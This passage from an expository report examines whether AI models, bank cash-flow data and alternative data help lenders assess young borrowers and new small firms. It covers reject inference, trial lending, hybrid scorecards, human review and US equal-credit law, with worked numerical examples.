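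The example is invented, and real banks' total small-business lending could have risen or fallen. Even if it rose at banks using AI, small firms as a whole might not have gained, because a distant bank may be winning customers from a local one. If it takes the safest ones, the local bank may become more cautious about lending to the rest.

The results on loan quality may also be compatible. Avaradi and colleagues found slightly higher shares of problem loans at high-AI banks, while Piao and colleagues found fewer defaults among distant small firms. The first result covers all of a bank's lending, including loans for property and to large companies, so distant small firms could do well while other borrowers did badly. Drăgan, Jiang and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence and Risk-Taking in Banking*, 2026) also associate AI with greater risk for the bank as a whole. But their index includes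 cloud computing and big data, and they attribute the risk partly to lower profits, whereas banks using more AI had higher profits in the San Francisco data.

The two US studies also cover different periods. The Census data run from 2017 to 2022, before most banks could have used generative AI in lending, while the San Francisco data run to the end of 2025. The later study's results are no better for small firms, even though newer tools can read business plans, contracts and correspondence, and so should be better than older ones at handling information that doesn't fit into a standard field. Banks may be using the tools mainly for other work, or the gap may reflect which banks adopted AI rather than AI's effect on their lending.

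Distant lending based on hard information may help established firms more than startups. A ten-year-old firm with tax returns, supplier records and a loan history could benefit greatly from a bank 500 miles away that can analyse them. A bakery that hasn't opened has none of these, and its best chance of a loan may be a local loan officer who knows the owner's previous work. Neither of the two studies reports results by firm age. If AI leads banks to compete for established firms everywhere and spend less on meeting new ones, startups could find it harder to borrow even while small-business lending grows.

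The evidence that AI can improve a bank's lending decisions is stronger than the evidence that it benefits startups. In *The Transformative Role of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Banking*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied more than 4.5 million loans at a Chinese bank that adopted AI under a policy mandate, which makes it less likely that the bank adopted it because its lending was already changing. AI alone improved credit ratings and loan performance only modestly, and the gains were larger when the bank added big data. However, a bank can also improve loan performance by refusing more applicants, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that more newcomers got loans.

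These studies compare banks, or the loans a bank made before and after a change, and none observes the same application judged with and without the model. The applicants may have changed too. Firms with weak accounts might stop applying to a bank that has replaced its loan officers with software. The bank's approval rate could then rise even though it had become harder for such firms to get a loan.

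Chen, Cheng and colleagues come closer in *The Value of Man in “AI + Man”* by studying the fintech lender whose model uses 20,000 variables. The model processes every small-business application and loan officers also take part in the decisions, so in principle researchers can see where human judgement changes the outcome. The officers may add what they have learned about the owner, but they may also favour people they know or approve loans to meet a target. Still, researchers cannot observe whether a refused firm would have repaid.

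## Does bank-account and other new data help borrowers with little history?

A year-old bakery may never have borrowed, but it has hundreds of transactions in its bank account. Lenders call the figures they take from such accounts cash-flow data. *Modernizing Access to Credit for Younger Entrepreneurs* (Hair, Howell and colleagues, 2025) reports that most fintech lenders use fewer than ten of these figures, usually from the last three months of statements. The figures include deposits, withdrawals, average balances, how much these vary, how often the account was overdrawn or nearly empty, and whether a cash-advance company collects daily payments.

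Two bakery owners could have identical credit files even if their businesses' bank accounts look very different. Suppose each bakery takes in $30,000 a month. One spends $27,000 and always has at least $8,000 in its account, while the other spends $29,900, overdraws twice and makes daily payments on a cash advance.

Bank data add a second signal to the earlier formula for noisy scores. In the earlier example, the group average was 660, and an applicant whose noisy record indicated 740 got a prediction of 685. If her bank account also indicates 740, and its noise is equally large and independent, the prediction rises to 698. If the account instead indicates 620, the prediction falls to 669.

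Banks have long held account data on their own customers, but they seldom used it to automate small loans. Lending departments often couldn't access it easily, and until recently statements were hard to process by computer. Fintech lenders started using this data in the early 2010s. In 2024, Experian and VantageScore launched consumer credit products that include it.

### One application, several lenders

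Hair and colleagues studied three fintech companies that served US small businesses between 2013 and 2024. Two were lenders, and the third was a platform that forwarded applications to 111 other lenders. The data cover about 1.1 million applications and 74,000 loans. The application total counts each forward separately, and the platform forwarded its 199,300 applications a total of 904,471 times.

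Owners under 40 were approved 21.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for older owners, and their credit scores were 17 points lower on average. Their bank statements looked much like those of older owners. Among borrowers from the two lenders, 15.5 percent of each age group defaulted. This is some evidence that lenders were too strict with younger owners, but it isn't proof, because average default rates don't show how often applicants just below the cut-off would have defaulted.

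The researchers got stronger evidence from the platform, which sent each application to five lenders on average. Every lender received the same bank data, but not all of them used it. To find out which did, the researchers trained two random forests on each lender's past decisions. One used the owner's credit score and basic facts about the firm, and the other also used the bank data. They classed a lender as cash-flow-intensive if the bank data made its approvals easier to predict, as it did for 53 of the 76 lenders with enough data. Some lenders near the cutoff are probably in the wrong class, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

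Suppose a cash-flow lender approves 23 percent of younger owners and 25 percent of older ones, while a lender that ignores bank data approves 7 percent and 11.4 percent of the same people. Younger owners are 2 points behind at the cash-flow lender and 4.4 points behind at the other, a difference of 2.4 points in their favour. One lender's general leniency doesn't affect this number, and applicant quality doesn't either, because both lenders judged the same applicants.

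The actual estimate was also 2.4 percentage points for owners under 40 compared with owners aged 50 and over, on an average approval rate of about 20 percent. Adding owners in their 40s to the comparison group reduced the estimate to 1.4 points. With the original comparison group, the effect was 3.9 points for owners with credit scores from 670 to 739 and 1.5 points for those with scores from 740 to 799. We would expect this pattern if lenders have the most doubt about borrowers with middling scores.

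The study measures the effect of applying to a cash-flow lender, and bank data are a likely but not certain reason for that effect. Hair and colleagues call the analysis causal, and it rules out differences between applicants as the explanation, but the two kinds of lender differ in more than their use of bank data. Cash-flow lenders made shorter loans and charged an average of 69 percent a year, compared with 35 percent at the other lenders. Younger owners also tend to have younger firms, so some of the effect could come from cash-flow lenders being less strict about how long a firm has been in business.

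High prices also limit the value of an approval. Among applicants with at least two offers, cash-flow lenders offered owners under 40 rates about 2 percentage points lower than the age gap at other lenders would predict. But offers in this comparison averaged 82 percent a year. Only about 4 percent of the platform's referrals of applications to lenders ended in a loan.

### Were these lenders just taking more risk?

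Less careful lending does not seem to explain why some lenders approve more young owners. If it did, the effect should weaken or disappear among strict lenders. When Hair and colleagues repeated the comparison using only lenders that approved no more than 10 percent of applicants, the effect grew to 4.6 percentage points, on an average approval rate of 4.4 percent. It also held among lenders that rarely approved anyone with a score below about 670.

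The platform had no repayment records, so the researchers looked at whether firms survived. Their staff searched online for the businesses behind 46,000 applications to see which still seemed to be open in September 2024. Firms that lenders had approved were 7 percentage points more likely to be open than those they had refused. Firms with young owners that cash-flow lenders had approved were no more likely to have closed than other approved firms.

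This is reassuring but rough evidence, since closing isn't the same as defaulting. The estimate also has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the survival rate for these firms could be a few points lower.

One of the two lenders assigned applications to loan officers at random, which allowed a cleaner test. Fifteen officers had handled enough applications for the researchers to measure how closely their decisions followed the bank data. With most officers, owners under 40 were about 6 percentage points less likely to be approved than owners of 50 and over, but that gap disappeared with the officers who relied most on bank data. Those officers approved slightly fewer applicants overall, and their loans defaulted no more often than other officers' loans.

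Random assignment made the applicants comparable across officers, but an officer who studies bank statements closely may also be better at the job in other ways. The heavy users of bank data were the top quarter of 15 officers, so the result depends on about four people. All three checks are evidence against reckless lending, but this one comes from a single lender with one set of products.

### Comparing two models at the extremes

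If bank data improve predictions, the lender also needs to know whose predictions change. An average for all young owners could hide this, because large falls for some could cancel out large rises for others. Hair and colleagues therefore developed a method they call Tail Analysis for Comparative Outcomes. It has four steps:

1. Train two models to predict default, one without bank data (*f*) and one with it (*g*).
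2. For each borrower, calculate the change in predicted default, *h* = *g* − *f*.
3. Pick out the tenth of borrowers with the largest falls (the "helped" tail) and the tenth with the largest rises (the "hurt" tail).
4. Divide a group's share of the helped tail by its share of the hurt tail.

A ratio of 1 means the group is equally common in both tails. Owners under 35 made up 15.0 percent of the helped tail and 11.0 percent of the hurt tail, a ratio of 1.37. The ratio was 1.34 for owners under 40 and 1.12 for owners under 50. The helped tail included only borrowers whose predicted default rate fell by at least 4.6 percentage points, a large change when the average was 16.7 percent.

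The ratio doesn't mean that 37 percent more young owners would get loans, and it ignores the 80 percent of borrowers in the middle. It also doesn't measure whether the new predictions are better. In a separate test of that, bank data raised AUC from 0.608 to 0.638 for owners under 35, and by only 0.008 for everyone else. But the gain was erratic at other age cutoffs (0.015 for owners under 40, 0.001 for those under 45 and 0.020 for those under 50), so the exact size of the advantage for young owners is doubtful.

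The researchers then applied the two models to applicants on the platform to see whether real lenders made similar judgements. After allowing for each lender's general leniency, cash-flow lenders were 1.7 percentage points more likely than other lenders to approve applicants in the helped tail. They were 1.2 percentage points less likely to approve those in the hurt tail, but this estimate was not statistically significant. Hair and colleagues take the difference as some evidence that bank data help some applicants get credit without shutting others out. But the estimate for the hurt tail is so imprecise that the losses could be as large as the gains.

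### Young firms whose owners have low scores

Howell and colleagues used the same method in their June 2025 study for FinRegLab, but looked at the age of the firm instead of the owner. They studied 38,021 loans from the same two lenders, so their results are not independent confirmation. They counted a loan as in default if it was more than 60 days late, if the lender had written it off, or if the borrower had needed it modified. By that measure, 17 percent of the loans defaulted.

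Bank data seemed to matter more for young firms. A bank balance about $64,000 higher was associated with a default rate 2.1 percentage points lower for firms under five years old and 1.0 point lower for older firms. The next table shows the results of adding bank data to a model that used the owner's credit score and basic facts about the firm. In the table, a low score is one below 700.

| Borrowers | AUC without bank data | AUC with bank data | Gain | Tail ratio |
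|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.652 | 0.663 | 0.011 | n/a |
| Young firms | 0.658 | 0.666 | 0.009 | 1.74 |
| Older firms | 0.647 | 0.659 | 0.012 | 0.79 |
| Low-score owners | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.015 | 3.63 |
| Young firms with low-score owners | 0.599 | 0.622 | 0.023 | 7.57 |

(Gains are calculated from unrounded figures.)

Adding bank-account data improved the model's accuracy slightly less for young firms as a whole than for older ones. The large gain was for young firms whose owners also had low credit scores. Even with the bank data, the model ranked these firms less accurately than it ranked borrowers in general without it.

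These firms were only about 8 percent of all borrowers, but they made up 24.7 percent of the helped tail and 3.3 percent of the hurt tail, a tail ratio of 7.573. Although the ratio is high, about two-thirds of these firms saw no large change in predicted risk. Roughly 30 percent saw a large fall, and 4 percent saw a large rise.

Such a lopsided result calls for caution. If both models are well calibrated for this group, its average prediction can't change much, because its actual default rate is the same whichever model the lender uses. Small rises for many firms in the middle would then have to balance the large falls for the 30 percent. Alternatively, the new model may give the credit score too little weight. A random forest usually considers only some of its inputs at each split, so adding 24 bank variables can reduce the score's influence even if they contain little information. The predictions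 for low-score owners would then move towards the average, although 25.4 percent of the young firms with low-score owners defaulted. The gain in AUC suggests that the bank data contain real information about these firms, but it doesn't show how much of the 7.573 comes from that information. Checking the new model's calibration within the group would help to settle this.

A more basic limit is that the sample includes no true startups and no owners without a credit score. One lender required a personal credit score of at least 600 and a year in business. The other required a score of at least 660 and one or two years in business, depending on the loan. Even the "young firms" had been trading for three years on average. Both lenders had also already used bank data to choose their borrowers, and overdrafts were about five times as common among applicants as among the firms that got loans. The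 study may therefore understate how well bank data would sort ordinary applicants, many of whose accounts are in worse shape.

For the bakery, the evidence therefore begins about a year after opening. Before then, its 23-year-old owner could offer statements from her personal account, but Zhao and Cochran's consumer study included too few people with short credit histories to show how much the statements would help.

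### Phones, shopping and schooling

Researchers have tested some other kinds of new data on people with no credit record, so the case that such data can help them is more direct.

In *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), Tobias Berg, Valentin Burg and colleagues studied about 270,000 purchases from a German online retailer that let customers pay after delivery. They used ten simple facts that the website could record, such as the customer's type of device, email provider and time of purchase, and whether they typed their name without capital letters. This "digital footprint" was slightly better than a credit bureau score at predicting who would fail to pay, with an AUC of 0.696 against 0.683. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.736, so the footprint contained information that the score lacked.

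About 6 percent of the customers had no bureau score. For them, the footprint's AUC was 0.722, at least as good as for everyone else. This is some of the clearest evidence that new data can sort people whom a bureau can't score. But the retailer was extending credit for only a few weeks on household purchases. A cheap phone or a late-night order might help predict whether someone will pay for a sofa but be of little use in predicting whether they will repay a five-year business loan. Some of the signals, such as whether a customer types capital letters, are also easy to change and would weaken if customers knew about them.

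In *Invisible Primes* (2022), Marco Di Maggio, Dimuthu Ratnadiwakara and Don Carmichael compared two models using data from a large US fintech platform. The platform's lending model included information such as education and employment alongside the credit record, while the other was a traditional model it maintained for reporting to regulators. Under the traditional model, borrowers would have been 60 percent more likely to be rejected, and those approved would have paid higher rates. The borrowers who gained most from the lending model had low scores and short credit histories but were unlikely to default.

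That group is similar to the borrowers this report covers, and the result is encouraging, but the two models differed in their statistical methods as well as their data. The traditional model was also only an approximation of what other lenders would have done, and a bank with a good scorecard of its own might have approved some of the same people.

Phone records can be used to score people who have neither a credit file nor a degree. Daniel Björkegren and Darrell Grissen (2020) matched a South American telecom company's call records to its customers' repayment of credit. The fifth of customers with the highest predicted risk were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth with the lowest. The method worked about as well for people without a financial history as for those with one. In Mexico, Laura Chioda, Paul Gertler and colleagues (2024) found that purchases through a delivery app could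 predict repayment for people with no credit history.

Lenders already use such data widely. Singhal and ElShazly mapped 448 firms around the world that develop credit scores from non-traditional data. About a third said they use mobile-money or digital-wallet records, and fewer than 2 percent said they use social media. In Zambia, the lender Eshandi scores people on their mobile-money transactions, SIM card age and spending. Paying school fees lowers a borrower's predicted risk, while frequent betting raises it. The system automatically approves a very small loan if the score is above 0.9.

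The report focuses on women, who lack the property and formal income that banks look for more often than men do. It draws on more than a million loan applications to Eshandi, where women scored slightly higher than men with similar characteristics. In 2024, 25 percent of female borrowers and 22 percent of male borrowers took four or more loans. Singhal and ElShazly see the repeat loans as a sign of reliable repayment.

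That may be right, but a high score is the lender's prediction and doesn't show that the borrower repaid. Eshandi also began by lending only to women, so its female customers may have had more time to qualify for repeat loans. Singhal and ElShazly say they did not evaluate how well the models perform. Their report shows that women are getting loans from these lenders, but it can't show how many would have been refused without the new data.

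The loans can also be very small. Kifiya, an Ethiopian firm that provides scores to banks, reports $340 million in credit for 713,000 small businesses, and says one programme lent $175 million to 544,000 women, or about $320 each. A loan of that size can buy stock for a market stall but is too small to equip a bakery, though repaying it does create a credit record.

### Who might lose out

New data are most obviously likely to leave out people with few digital traces. A market trader who deals in cash may run a sound business that hardly appears in any account. If lenders come to expect data, missing data could count against her more than it does now. Singhal and ElShazly answer that in most countries far more women have a mobile phone than a bank account, so phone data leave out fewer people than bank records do. Some lenders also digitise paper records. In Uganda and Ghana, the Grameen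 Foundation's LedgerLink app, which works offline, records savings, loan repayments and attendance at village savings groups. Such efforts reduce the number of people without data, but they don't help someone who belongs to no savings group and shares a relative's phone.

New data can also act as a proxy for a protected trait. An iPhone costs more than most Android phones, so the type of device partly indicates income, and income differs by race and sex. Education and location raise the same problem. Hair and colleagues argue that plain deposits and withdrawals are less prone to this problem than data on schooling or shopping habits. When they compared the owners most helped and most hurt by the new data, owners from ZIP codes with larger Black populations were not significantly more common in either group. Women were slightly more common among those most hurt, although women with low scores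 benefited strongly.

These results suggest that basic bank data don't greatly harm either group, at least among people who already had loans. Poorer applicants may still be harmed, because deposits also reflect income. In Zhao and Cochran's simulations, cash-flow data reduced approvals for lower-income people.

Privacy is a harder trade-off. A bank statement can reveal a medical bill, a political donation or a visit to a casino. Lenders don't need most of this, since totals and balances were enough to improve predictions in the two US studies. But such details can also predict repayment, as Eshandi's use of betting and school fees shows, so lenders are tempted to look further. Borrowers who need the money and have no other offer may also have little real choice about consenting. If people share a phone, one person's betting could raise another's predicted risk.

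Lenders have good reason to treat volatile income as a warning sign. Howell and colleagues found that when deposits varied by about $14,000 more, default rates were 3.1 percentage points higher for young firms and 1.9 points higher for older ones. But a few months of statements can misrepresent a seasonal firm's income, which makes scoring inaccurate as well as unfair. A bakery that specialises in wedding cakes might take in $15,000 a month in winter and $45,000 a month in summer. Three months of statements ending in March would show half its average income, and three months ending in August would show one and a half times its average. A full year of statements would fix this, but only for firms that have been open that long.

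Finally, sharing bank data may not stay voluntary in practice. A lender might have five equal groups of applicants whose bank data would put their default risk at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent. If nobody shares, the lender assumes 6 percent for everyone. The two safest groups gain by sharing, and once they do, the average for the rest rises to 8 percent. The 6 percent group then gains by sharing, which raises the average for the remaining two groups to 9 percent. Once the 8 percent group shares too, the lender treats anyone who still refuses as a 10 percent risk, even a borrower from the 2 percent group who withheld her data for privacy.

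Real markets won't unravel this completely, because many people refuse to share their data out of habit or distrust, and the lender knows it. The lender could also keep treating everyone who refuses as a 6 percent risk, but it would lose money if their average risk were higher. In a theoretical paper on data sharing by bank customers, Zhiguo He, Jing Huang and Jidong Zhou (2023) show that all borrowers can end up worse off even if each is free to refuse. The owner of a bakery that opened last week hasn't refused anything, but she has no business statements to share. Unless the lender asks why, she may look like someone with something to hide.

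## What can lenders change in the model and the decision rule?

Even if the lender can't get any new kind of data about the 23-year-old, it can change how it treats past refusals, make some loans to learn from the results, fit and test its model differently, or have a person look at her application.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them. Some lenders fill in the missing outcomes with estimates, a practice called reject inference. One common method, parceling, sorts refused applicants into bands by score. Suppose 10 percent of approved borrowers in a band defaulted, and the lender assumes that refused applicants in the band are one and a half times as likely to default. It labels a random 15 of every 100 refused applicants in the band as defaulters and the other 85 as repayers, then retrains the model on approved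 and refused applicants together.

The multiplier is a guess. If only 8 percent would have defaulted, the new model learns almost twice the true risk, and the lender can't detect the mistake from its own data. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that if refusals depended on risks the data don't capture, reject inference rests entirely on expert judgement that nobody can test. A lender can avoid the guess by assuming no extra risk, but then it mostly trains the model on the model's own predictions.

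Bücker re-examined data from a German bank that approved 4,000 of 9,780 applicants. Of those approved, 169 defaulted. Depending on how many of the other 5,780 would have defaulted, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7 to 61 percent. The extremes are implausible, but the approved loans alone aren't enough to determine the true rate.

Kozodoi and colleagues tested several methods on the loans that the fintech company Monedo had approved at random in Spain. In the table, a loan is bad if payments are at least three months late, and the last column is an average over approval rates of 20 to 40 percent.

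| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those the model would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Leave them out, reweight approved loans | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every refused applicant as bad made results much worse, and most of the other methods made little difference. The best method was self-learning, which the researchers developed themselves. It first discards the refused applicants who look either least or most like approved borrowers. A logistic regression then labels the clearest remaining cases, and a boosted model trains on the enlarged data. The cycle repeats until the estimated results stop improving.

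Discarding applicants contributed most to the gain. That is discouraging for people with almost empty files, who may be among the applicants least like past borrowers. The method could improve predictions overall without making them any more accurate for this group.

Kozodoi and colleagues found refused applicants more useful for testing a model than for training it. They assigned each one a random outcome, with the odds set by the lender's existing score, calculated the model's AUC across all applicants, accepted and refused, and averaged the results over many draws. This cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. In their profit simulation, better testing raised profit by up to 5.7 cents per dollar lent, compared with 2.1 cents for self-learning. But a lender that learns its true default rate may well approve fewer people.

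Researchers still disagree about whether reject inference is worth doing. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) found little evidence in earlier studies that the standard methods improve scorecards. *Reject Inference* (2025) reports that some people in the field attribute any benefit to chance, while others see moderate gains. They disagree partly because most studies tested their methods only on approved borrowers. The benefit also depends on the lender. *Towards a Better Microcredit Decision* (2022) notes that the method fails if all refused applicants are bad risks or if the lender approves people at random.

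Accuracy can also make reject inference look better than it is. Bücker cites a 2026 study by Bruno Scarone and Ricardo Baeza-Yates in which repeated retraining with reject inference could raise accuracy while recall, the share of defaulters the model catches, collapsed. If 50 of 1,000 applicants would default, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 95 percent accurate but catches none of the defaulters.

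### Lending a little in order to learn

By making a trial loan, a lender can see whether an applicant repays instead of guessing. Suppose it makes 1,000 one-year loans of $500 to randomly chosen applicants just below its cut-off, and 12 percent default. If it recovers 40 percent of the principal, it loses $300 on each of the 120 defaults, or $36,000. The other 880 borrowers pay about $48,000 in interest at 10.9 percent, and funding the loans costs the lender $25,000. The lender loses about $13,000 on the trial before staff costs.

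Suppose half of the trial borrowers had kept their card balances low, and 4 percent of them defaulted, compared with 20 percent of the rest. The lender can then start offering $5,000 loans to applicants with low balances. At 10.9 percent interest, each loan earns about $153 after funding costs and expected losses, so 86 loans cover the trial's $13,000 cost. If card balances had made no difference, the lender would have spent that money to learn that its cut-off was about right.

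A smaller trial is cheaper but may be inconclusive. Cutting each half from 500 loans to 50 would raise the standard errors of the two default rates from 0.9 and 1.8 percentage points to 2.8 and 5.7.

It also matters how far below the cut-off the lender experiments. If 66 percent of the trial borrowers defaulted, as in Monedo's random sample, the lender would lose $198,000 of principal on the 1,000 loans. Staying near the cut-off limits the losses but reveals little about people far below it. A compromise is to approve one in ten applicants just below the cut-off and one in a hundred further down, and count each trial loan as 10 or 100 applicants respectively in the analysis. This works only if the trial borrowers are chosen at random, because if staff pick them, the lender learns only about the kind of applicant staff favor.

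*Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) simulated lenders facing several kinds of borrower. Under two policies that sometimes made loans to gather information, lenders lost less from poor decisions than under a policy of always choosing what looked best at the time, and they spread their loans across more kinds of borrower. With only one kind of borrower, experimenting had no such advantage, because the lender learned enough from ordinary lending. Scarone and Baeza-Yates propose approving a small share of applicants who would otherwise be refused, according to PulseAugur's *credit scoring models may show false improvements due to evaluation flaws*, an automated summary of their work.

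Lenders have reasons to limit trial loans. Once trial borrowers have repaid, competitors can see their improved credit files and win them over without having paid for the trial. Repaying $500 is also weak evidence that someone can repay $100,000, so trials probably help card applicants more than the owner of a new bakery.

The 120 people who default are also worse off, because their short credit records now include a default. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) cites work showing that such experiments can place an unfair burden on one group. Small loans and lenient collection would reduce the harm, but the lender would have to count the leniency as part of the experiment's cost.

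### Fitting the model to thin files

A lender could build a separate model for thin files. The difficulty is the small number of loans, and Blattner and Nelson's separate models for minority applicants barely changed the accuracy gap. A less drastic option is to combine the group's own record with that of a similar group:

estimate = w × own default rate + (1 − w) × related default rate, where w = n ÷ (n + m)

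Here n is the number of loans to the group, and m sets how much the lender trusts the related data. Suppose 8 percent of 50 thin-file borrowers defaulted on personal loans, while 5 percent of the lender's thin-file card customers default. With m at 150, w is 0.25 and the estimate is 5.75 percent, just under a 6 percent cut-off, so the lender starts approving these applicants. If their default rate stays at 8 percent, then after 1,000 loans the estimate is 7.6 percent and the lender stops. Using related data can therefore help a group whose early default rate was high by chance, but the lender will lose some money if the two groups turn out to differ.

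*RMT-Net* (2022) trains one model to predict approval and default together. Approval decisions exist for every applicant, so the model has far more data to learn from than it would with default records alone. But if past refusals were mistaken, it may learn those mistakes.

Reweighting makes the loans the lender already has count for more. Suppose thin-file applicants are 10 percent of all applicants but received only 50 of 5,000 loans. Each of their loans gets a weight of 10, and every other loan a weight of about 0.91. The model now pays more attention to thin files, but it still has only 50 outcomes to go on. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

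(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

In this example, the 5,000 reweighted loans provide about as much information as 2,750 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of applicants who never got a loan, because they have no loans to weight.

### A scorecard with a learned correction

Kanziga and colleagues tried to keep a readable scorecard while gaining some of the accuracy of boosted trees. They fitted a logistic regression, trained boosted trees on its errors, and added part of the trees' correction back:

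prediction = scorecard prediction + α × correction

The weight α ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 in the East African data and is largest when the scorecard's prediction is near 50 percent. If the scorecard predicts 10 percent, α is about 0.42, so a correction of −12 points lowers the prediction by 5 points, to 5 percent, before a final calibration step.

To measure how much of a prediction the scorecard explains, they divided the scorecard's prediction by the sum of that prediction and the size of the weighted correction. In the example, this is 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67. They called a case fully interpretable at 0.9 or above (6.4 percent of cases), partially interpretable from 0.7 to 0.9 (34.1 percent), and "ML-driven" below 0.7 (59.4 percent). The last label is a little strong, because the scorecard can supply two-thirds of such a prediction, as it does in the example. A smaller correction is also enough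 to put someone with a low prediction in this group.

The results for thin files should be read with caution, because a "thin file" here meant a low combined score for schooling, phone access and formal work, and the models predicted who had a bank account. AUC was 0.782 with the scorecard (95 percent confidence interval 0.70 to 0.85), 0.840 with the hybrid (0.77 to 0.91) and 0.856 with boosted trees alone. The hybrid's gain of 0.058 over the scorecard was about four times its gain in the full sample, but the intervals are wide because only about 37 of the 1,559 people in the group had an account.

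Whether people could get an explanation also varied with their education. The correction drove 68 percent of predictions for people with at most primary education and 36 percent for those with more schooling. A lender using such a model might find it hardest to explain refusals to the applicants who most need to know what to change.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A lender can report a range with each score. If 8 percent of 50 similar borrowers defaulted, the true default rate could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 15.5 percent. With 5,000 similar borrowers, the range is about 7.2 to 8.8 percent. A lender that sets its cut-off at a 6 percent default rate could automatically refuse an applicant scored from the larger group and send one scored from the smaller group to a loan officer.

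That rule would miss the 23-year-old. Her lender may have thousands of past loans to people with similar files and know precisely that 8.3 percent of them default, without knowing whether she is a 2 percent or a 20 percent risk. A more useful rule would refer applicants when a reviewer could realistically find something that would change the decision.

Suppose a reviewer looks at the 500 thin-file applicants with clean records, 325 of them good borrowers, and judges 80 percent of each type correctly. The reviewer approves 260 good borrowers and 35 bad ones, whose combined default rate is 4.1 percent. At $100 per review, this adds about $170 to the cost of each loan made, which a lender can bear on a $10,000 loan but not on a $500 one. A reviewer who is right less than about 65 percent of the time can't get the approved group's default rate under the 6 percent cut-off.

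There is little direct evidence on how accurate reviewers are. At the Belgian mail-order company, orders that the score rejected but staff approved defaulted about three times as often as those the score accepted, though they may still have been better than the orders staff also rejected. Most loan officers in Hair and colleagues' study approved younger owners less often, but those who relied heavily on bank data did not, and their loans performed no worse. So the benefit of review seems to depend on what information the reviewer uses. Neither study randomly assigned uncertain cases to a person or a model, which would be the clearest test.

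Review can also spoil the data for the next model if staff don't record their reasons. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, an older statistical correction that models the approval decision outperformed self-learning once staff overrode more than about a fifth of decisions for reasons missing from the model's data. The correction did badly when there were few overrides.

### Testing by file thickness and firm age

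A lender that checks only its overall results can miss a model that works badly for newcomers. It should test the model separately on borrowers with short and long credit files, and on young and old firms. Each test should check how well the model ranks borrowers and whether its predicted default rates are accurate. Howell and colleagues' comparison of young and older firms shows that lenders' data can support the ranking test.

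Adjusting predicted default rates to match actual ones may be the easiest improvement. In the East African data, the scorecard's average squared error fell from 0.158 to 0.088 when Kanziga and colleagues passed its predictions through a fitted curve. The full hybrid model's error was only slightly lower, at 0.085. Their scorecard started out badly calibrated because of how they had weighted the training data, so other lenders may gain less. A single curve fitted to all borrowers can also leave the predictions wrong for those with little credit history.

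False refusals (refused applicants who would have repaid) are harder to count. To count them, a lender has to make trial loans or get records of the applicants' other debts. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out that buying such records is unrealistic for some lenders.

Tests on small groups are also unreliable. To measure a 5 percent default rate with a standard error of one percentage point, a lender needs about 475 loans in the group. A small bank may have to combine several years of loans to young firms, or group firms into only two broad age bands.

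Ratios of approval rates are especially unstable when few applicants are approved. If a lender approves 1 of 400 thin-file applicants and 2 of 400 others, the ratio is 0.5, and one more thin-file approval makes it 1. Kanziga and colleagues could not calculate the ratio for predictions driven by the correction, because the model gave no one in the comparison groups a positive result and the denominator was zero. They warn against reading the blank entries in their results as evidence of fairness. A lender should report the counts next to any such ratio.

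### Can a refused applicant get approved later?

Two models with the same approval rates can differ greatly in how hard they make it for refused applicants to get approved later. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, measure the smallest change that would get each person approved, giving more weight to changes that are harder to make. For a logistic model, this measure is the applicant's distance from the cut-off, in log odds, divided by how far the score moves per unit of effort.

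They applied the measure to 9,195 US mortgages from 2018. Women the model refused needed more effort to reach approval than men it refused, even when the model approved women and men at nearly equal rates. The size of this gap varied a lot between runs. All the borrowers had received mortgages, so these refusals were the model's predictions and not lenders' actual decisions. The study didn't cover thin files.

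Such advice may be of little use, as one example shows. For an applicant earning $92,000 with a credit score of 662, the method produced five plans, each requiring a higher score, lower debt relative to income, a smaller loan, more income and a co-borrower. One plan required about $7,000 of extra income and another $99,000, yet the method rated them as almost equally hard. The results depend heavily on the weights, which a lender would have to base on what applicants can actually do.

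A borrower can't undo past missed payments, but a short credit history gets longer with time. The 23-year-old can pay down her card now, and in 22 months she will no longer count as new to credit under FICO's definition. A lender could tell her which of these would change its decision, if it keeps its rule the same long enough for the advice to remain correct. A two-year minimum trading period is just as clear for the bakery, but the owner would have to open and stay in business for two years without the loan she needs to start.

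## What do the law and regulators require for these applicants?

If a bank refuses the 23-year-old because she has only fourteen months of credit history, it usually hasn't broken any discrimination law. The main US law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, at first covered only sex and marital status. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists the grounds added in 1976: race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the use of certain consumer-protection rights. Neither a short credit history nor running a small or new firm is on the list. To bring a claim, she would normally have to connect the refusal to one of the listed grounds.

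This gap also has an advantage for her. A lender can openly favour people with short files, for instance by offering a card only to first-time borrowers. It has less freedom to offer a cheap loan to the under-30s. According to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, better terms for an age group under 62 are legal only in a "special purpose credit program", which has to meet extra conditions. (Regulation B is the set of rules that puts ECOA into practice.)

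### What ECOA does for firms and for people with short files

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers business loans as well as personal ones, whether a loan officer or a model makes the decision. When the applicant is a company, the lender can't discriminate based on the race, sex or other protected traits of its officers or the people it deals with. For example, a bank can't turn down a bakery because of its owner's national origin, or that of the people who live near the building she offers as collateral.

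A bank may require the owners of a closely held company to personally guarantee a loan even if the company is creditworthy, as long as it doesn't do so only for firms owned by women or minorities. But a lender can't require a cosigner for an individual who qualifies alone. A lender also can't refuse people because they come from a particular country, though it may consider their immigration status.

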